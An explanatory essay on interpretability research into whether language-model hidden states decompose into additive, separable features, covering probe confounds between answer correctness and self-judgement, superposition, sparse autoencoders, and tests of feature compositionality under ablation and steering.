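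The condition on dimension matters. Suppose a model represents the numbers 0 to 99 as evenly spaced points on a line. Every number is ten times its tens digit plus its units digit, so each vector is exactly the sum of a tens vector and a units vector. But no linear map can swap the tens digits 1 and 2 while leaving the other digits unchanged. Such a map would have to keep 30 and 31 in place, and a linear map that fixes two points on a line fixes the whole line. The additive fit splits the single quantity the model represents into two digits that it may not represent separately.

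The condition rules out little in practice, because noise in real embeddings almost always makes the averaged vectors span the maximum number of dimensions. Averaging also produces fitted vectors that are exact sums, whatever the data. Even random embeddings would almost certainly give fitted sums that satisfy the theorem, so the only evidence is how small the interaction residual is.

### What the fit cannot determine

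Any invertible linear map preserves additivity. If h = mean + word + context, then Ah = A(mean) + A(word) + A(context) for any matrix A. Suppose the colour shift is (1, 0) and the object shift is (0, 1). A map that keeps the colour shift and sends the object shift to (0.9, 0.1) raises the cosine between them from 0 to 0.99, but the embeddings remain exact sums and the swaps from the theorem still exist. Trager and colleagues show that the best-fitting sums are the same whichever inner product is used to define length and angle. The fit therefore can't show that two factors are at right angles.

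Nor can it identify natural axes within a factor. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, give the general argument. If a matrix A turns hidden features z into activations y = Az, then for any invertible matrix M we can also write

y = (AM)(M⁻¹z)

Different sets of vectors and features can describe the same activations. For example, if the colour vectors vary in two directions, the fit doesn't show whether the model's internal variables are hue and brightness or two mixtures of them.

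The experimenter chooses the factors. Suppose every word is assigned a random vector and each caption is represented by the average of its words' vectors. With enough coordinates, the captions are exact sums that span the maximum number of dimensions, so they satisfy the theorem even though nothing has been learned. An exact fit also doesn't show that later layers use the factors. When Arora and colleagues removed one very regular component of the hidden state in the month-interval task, Llama's accuracy barely changed.

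### Readable features that do not add

Separate features can also exist without additivity. Let a and b be two features with values of −1 or +1, and suppose the model gives their product a direction of its own:

h = (a, b, L × ab)

The first coordinate gives a exactly, and the second gives b exactly. But the double difference is (0, 0, 4L), and the additive model accounts for only 2/(2 + L²) of the variance. This share is two thirds for L = 1, which is also the average for pure noise on a two-by-two grid, and about 2% for L = 10.

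Whether a classifier uses only the clean coordinate depends on its training data. If b is always +1 in that data, the two values of a differ by (2, 0, 2L), so the classifier will use both the first and third coordinates. When b = −1, the third coordinate has the opposite sign, so for any L above 1 this classifier gets every case wrong.

Editing is also harder than reading. When b = +1, changing only the first coordinate from +1 to −1 gives (−1, 1, L), a state that no input produces. Later layers that read a and those that read the product would receive contradictory information.

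Products of this kind occur in trained models. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* examined a model trained on the board game Othello. Linear probes can read the board from the model's hidden states, and the paper found that one set of vectors for squares, another for colours, and a matrix that binds them together underlie the separate probe directions. A tensor product multiplies each coordinate of one vector by each coordinate of the other, so the effect of a colour depends on the square it occupies.

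### Correctness and self-judgement

An experimenter can also label a direction with the wrong factor, especially if two factors usually occur together. For example, Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, studied whether probes trained to tell correct answers from wrong ones instead detect the model's judgement of whether its answer is correct.

Lu tested four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on maths problems and on questions about film actors. Each model answered every question eight times. Lu kept the questions that a model had answered both correctly and wrongly, chose one answer of each kind at random, and asked the model in a separate turn whether it believed the answer. Lu then kept only the pairs where both judgements were confident. Lu took the hidden states from the last token of each answer, before the request for a judgement.

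This gives four groups:

- A: correct answers that the model endorsed
- B: correct answers that it rejected
- C: wrong answers that it endorsed
- D: wrong answers that it rejected

Lu averaged the hidden states in each group and computed two directions:

correctness = [(A − C) + (B − D)] / 2

self-judgement = [(A − B) + (C − D)] / 2

The correctness and self-judgement directions each compare the two values of one factor while giving both values of the other equal weight. An ordinary probe does not weight the other factor equally. If the model endorses 90% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones, and the effects add, the average difference between correct and wrong answers is the correctness direction plus half of the self-judgement direction.

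Groups B and C show which part dominates, because correctness should rank B above C and self-judgement should rank C above B. Lu took the plain difference between correct and wrong answers in one subject and applied it to the other. In all eight combinations of model and direction of transfer, a random C was more likely than not to score higher than a random B, with probabilities from 0.57 to 0.87.

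The table gives results for the two balanced directions on the same groups. Each number is the probability that the direction ranks a random pair in the order its name implies. Chance is 0.5.

| Test questions | Self-judgement | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Same subject, new questions | 0.65 to 0.92 | Below 0.5 in seven of eight cases |
| The other subject | 0.57 to 0.93 | 0.17 to 0.44 |
| MMLU and TruthfulQA, two multiple-choice tests | 0.54 to 0.82 | 0.21 to 0.49 |

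The correctness direction does worse than chance, but this can happen even when the effects add exactly, so it doesn't show that these models have no usable direction for correctness. For example, correctness might add (1, 1) and self-judgement might add (4, 0).

| Group | Hidden state | Score along (1, 1) | Score along (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| D: wrong, rejected | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| B: correct, rejected | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
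| C: wrong, endorsed | (4, 0) | 4 | 0 |
| A: correct, endorsed | (5, 1) | 6 | 1 |

Balanced averaging recovers the correctness shift exactly, as (1, 1). Using this shift as a probe still ranks C above B, because it points partly in the same direction as the larger self-judgement shift. Using (0, 1) as the probe instead, which is perpendicular to the self-judgement shift, identifies every correct answer.

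Another of Lu's analyses fits this explanation. In every transfer between subjects, scores along the correctness direction depended more on self-judgement than on correctness. Removing the overlap before testing would show whether a separate signal for correctness remains. The sample is also unusual because it contains only confident judgements on questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong.

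The result for ordinary probes is solid, though. A probe trained on correctness labels may not measure correctness, even if it transfers to a new subject. This makes it more plausible that Lampinen and colleagues' factuality probe tracked what the speaker sincerely claimed.

### More features than dimensions

So far each factor has had its own directions, but a model may have more features than its hidden states have dimensions. It can still represent them as a sum of vectors if the vectors overlap, which researchers call superposition. For example, three features in a plane could have the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Every hidden state is then an exact sum of the active features' vectors. But the state (1, 1) could mean that the third feature is active or that the other two are, so a perfect additive model doesn't guarantee that we can recover the features.

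Superposition works best when few features are active at once. Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, argue that it also matters which features occur together. They trained a small network to compress 40 features into 12 dimensions and then reconstruct them, which it did with only 5.9% of the variance unexplained. The features formed two groups of 20, with at most one active in each group at a time. Vectors within a group overlapped, while those from different groups were at right angles. The values of a factor, such as colours for a single object, also exclude one another, so language models might well develop separate subspaces for colour and object if they faced the same pressures.

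Barin-Pacela and colleagues distinguish between features that a model represents linearly and features that a linear probe can read. For a million features with 100 active at once, they estimate that recovering the features takes about 920 dimensions with nonlinear methods and about 20,000 with linear ones. These figures leave out unknown constants, so only the large gap between them is informative.

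A sparse autoencoder is a nonlinear method for finding such features. Its encoder turns a hidden state into a long list of activations zᵢ, most of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each activation by a learned dictionary vector dᵢ and adds the results:

h ≈ constant + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + ...

Training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active features. The reconstruction is additive in the features by design, so its additivity isn't a discovery about the language model.

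### When summed features have effects that do not sum

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, tested whether the effects of such features on a model's output also add. They repeated the following steps for each prompt:

1. They took the hidden state at one layer and token and found its 16 most active features.
2. They kept or dropped each feature at random, with equal probability, by subtracting the contributions zᵢdᵢ of the dropped ones. Everything else in the hidden state stayed the same, including the autoencoder's reconstruction error.
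3. They ran the remaining layers and recorded one number, such as the score of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one.
4. They did this for 384 subsets, fitted one effect per feature on 256 of them, and predicted the output for the other 128.

Their additivity residual is the share of the output's variance across subsets that the best sum of individual effects leaves unexplained. With only two features, it is

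residual = D² / (16V)

where D is the double difference of the four outputs and V is their variance. A pairwise model adds a term for every pair of features, which makes 120 extra terms for 16 features.

The hidden state is an exact sum in every subset, so any residual must come from later layers. The residual would be zero if those layers were linear over the tested states. Suppose a unit outputs 0 until its input exceeds 1.5, then outputs the excess, and each of two features adds 1 to that input. Either feature alone produces 0 and both together produce 0.5, so the double difference is 0.5 and the residual is one third. Attention can also create interactions, because it multiplies parts of the hidden state together.

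Ma and colleagues tested Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B on six tasks, including copying a name, recalling a fact and comparing numbers. At one fairly late layer per model, the median residual ranged from 0.015 to 0.082 over the 18 combinations of model and task. Individual effects therefore explained 92% to 98% of the variance in typical prompts. The median residual was higher in the earliest layers tested, at 0.11 to 0.32.

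These low values alone don't show that the features are natural units, because if the continuation were linear, the residual would be zero for any choice of vectors. Ma and colleagues therefore rotated the 16 contributions into 16 other vectors with the same span and sum. The rotation leaves the mean and covariance of the edited hidden states unchanged, so the edits are equally large on average. The original features had a lower median residual in all 18 settings, though sometimes only slightly.

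| Setting | Original features | Rotated features |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, verb agreement | 0.022 | 0.120 |
| Llama, comparing numbers | 0.063 | 0.178 |
| Gemma, recalling facts | 0.056 | 0.094 |
| Mistral, comparing numbers | 0.065 | 0.066 |

This comparison is better evidence for the features than the low residuals are, because it depends on the choice of axes. But the features' unequal sizes could explain part of the gap. Each original feature is either fully present or absent, so when nothing else changes, one number captures its effect exactly, however curved the output is along its direction. Rotation spreads a large contribution over several vectors, so random subsets of them contain intermediate amounts of it, and the curvature appears as an interaction. Comparing the features with other vectors whose sizes are just as unequal would separate this explanation from one based on meaning.

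The pairwise model predicted the ranking of unseen subsets better in all 18 settings, raising the average rank correlation from 0.978 to 0.996. Replacing the pairs with the same number of random three-way terms worked less well, so the improvement isn't just due to having more terms to fit.

Residuals were usually lower in later layers, but this was also true of the rotated features, so part of the decline must come from having fewer layers left to run. Halving the size of each removed contribution also lowered the residual in eight of nine settings, as expected if later layers are smooth and nearly linear over short distances.

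Additivity was much weaker for steering. Ma and colleagues added combinations of 16 published steering vectors to Llama and measured its accuracy on 1,400 exam questions. The sum of individual effects left a residual of 0.64. The pairwise model reduced this to 0.39 and raised the rank correlation from 0.587 to 0.779. Some of the contrast with the other tasks may arise because accuracy changes only when Llama's top answer changes, so it can jump even if the underlying scores change smoothly.

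### Evidence that would support disentangled features

Testing on held-out combinations of features is stricter than checking for a good fit. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* describes the version neuroscientists use, in which researchers train a classifier to tell circles from triangles using only red shapes, then test it on blue ones. This classifier would fail on the product example above when L is greater than 1, even though both features can be read out perfectly.

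Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, applied this test to Llama and Qwen models. The models had to answer "left" or "right" to four made-up words, and a hidden context sometimes reversed all the correct answers without warning. In some sessions, the model inferred the reversal from a single error and answered the other words correctly. Zeng and Wang trained classifiers to recognise the context from two of the words and tested them on the other two. The classifiers were 85% accurate in the sessions with successful inference and 75% accurate in the others. The context shifts of different words had average cosines of about 0.50 and 0.41, so the classifiers generalised well even though the shifts were far from identical.

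Zeng and Wang also trained models to make such shifts more parallel, without training them to predict the task's text. The share of sessions with successful inference rose from 16% to 43%. This is causal evidence that parallel shifts help inference, but the training used labels for the hidden context and may have taught the models more than parallel shifts. Training with shuffled labels would help separate these effects.

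Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data with known features, where some pairs of features occurred together only in the test set. When an iterative method computed the features using the true dictionary, accuracy on the new combinations was about 97%, even with 10,000 features. The autoencoders' features gave no consistent advantage over a linear probe on the raw vectors. Replacing the encoder with the iterative method didn't close the gap with the true dictionary, because the learned dictionary vectors pointed in the wrong directions. The researchers could not run the same test on real text because, they say, no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in natural language.

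To show that features can be *changed* separately, researchers need to intervene on one factor and measure the others. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) did this in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, using sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. Most sparse features predicted only one of these concepts. But when they steered Pythia-70M or Gemma-2-2B with the best feature for a concept, probes on the last layer often showed changes in several concepts.

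The selectivity score divides the effect on the intended concept by the summed effects on all values of the other concepts. Average scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the model and autoencoder. The sum covers seven to nine values, so at a score of 0.25, the average side effect was about half as large as the intended effect.

The effects of steering with two features still added almost perfectly. The sum of the separate changes predicted the combined change with an R² of 0.98 to 1.00. But if one feature usually causes most of the change, its effect alone might predict the combined change almost as well, so the larger separate effect would be a useful baseline. Even perfect addition wouldn't show that each feature controls a single concept. One feature could change sentiment by 2 and tense by 1, another could change sentiment by 1 and tense by 2, and the two together could change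 each by exactly 3.

An intervention can also show that a piece of information is concentrated in one place. Huang and Hahn split GPT-2's hidden states into perpendicular subspaces without labels. They replaced the value of one subspace at a time with its value from an input that differed in a single respect, such as the previous token. On a scale where 0 means that all subspaces had equal effects and values near 1 mean that one subspace had nearly all the effect, their subspaces averaged 0.71 and random subspaces averaged 0.21. A subspace that contains most of the information about one variable may also contain other variables, so a measure of side effects, like the one Mueller and colleagues used, is also needed.

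Finally, a feature should have the same effect in different contexts. Ma and colleagues fitted a new set of 16 effects for every prompt, so their residuals could be low even if a feature favoured the right answer in one prompt and the wrong answer in another. A stricter test would estimate each feature's effect on some prompts and use the sum of these effects to predict the output for new combinations of features in other prompts. The steering vector that pushed Gemma towards "Yes" in one conversation and "No" in another would fail this test, even if its effects added perfectly within each conversation.
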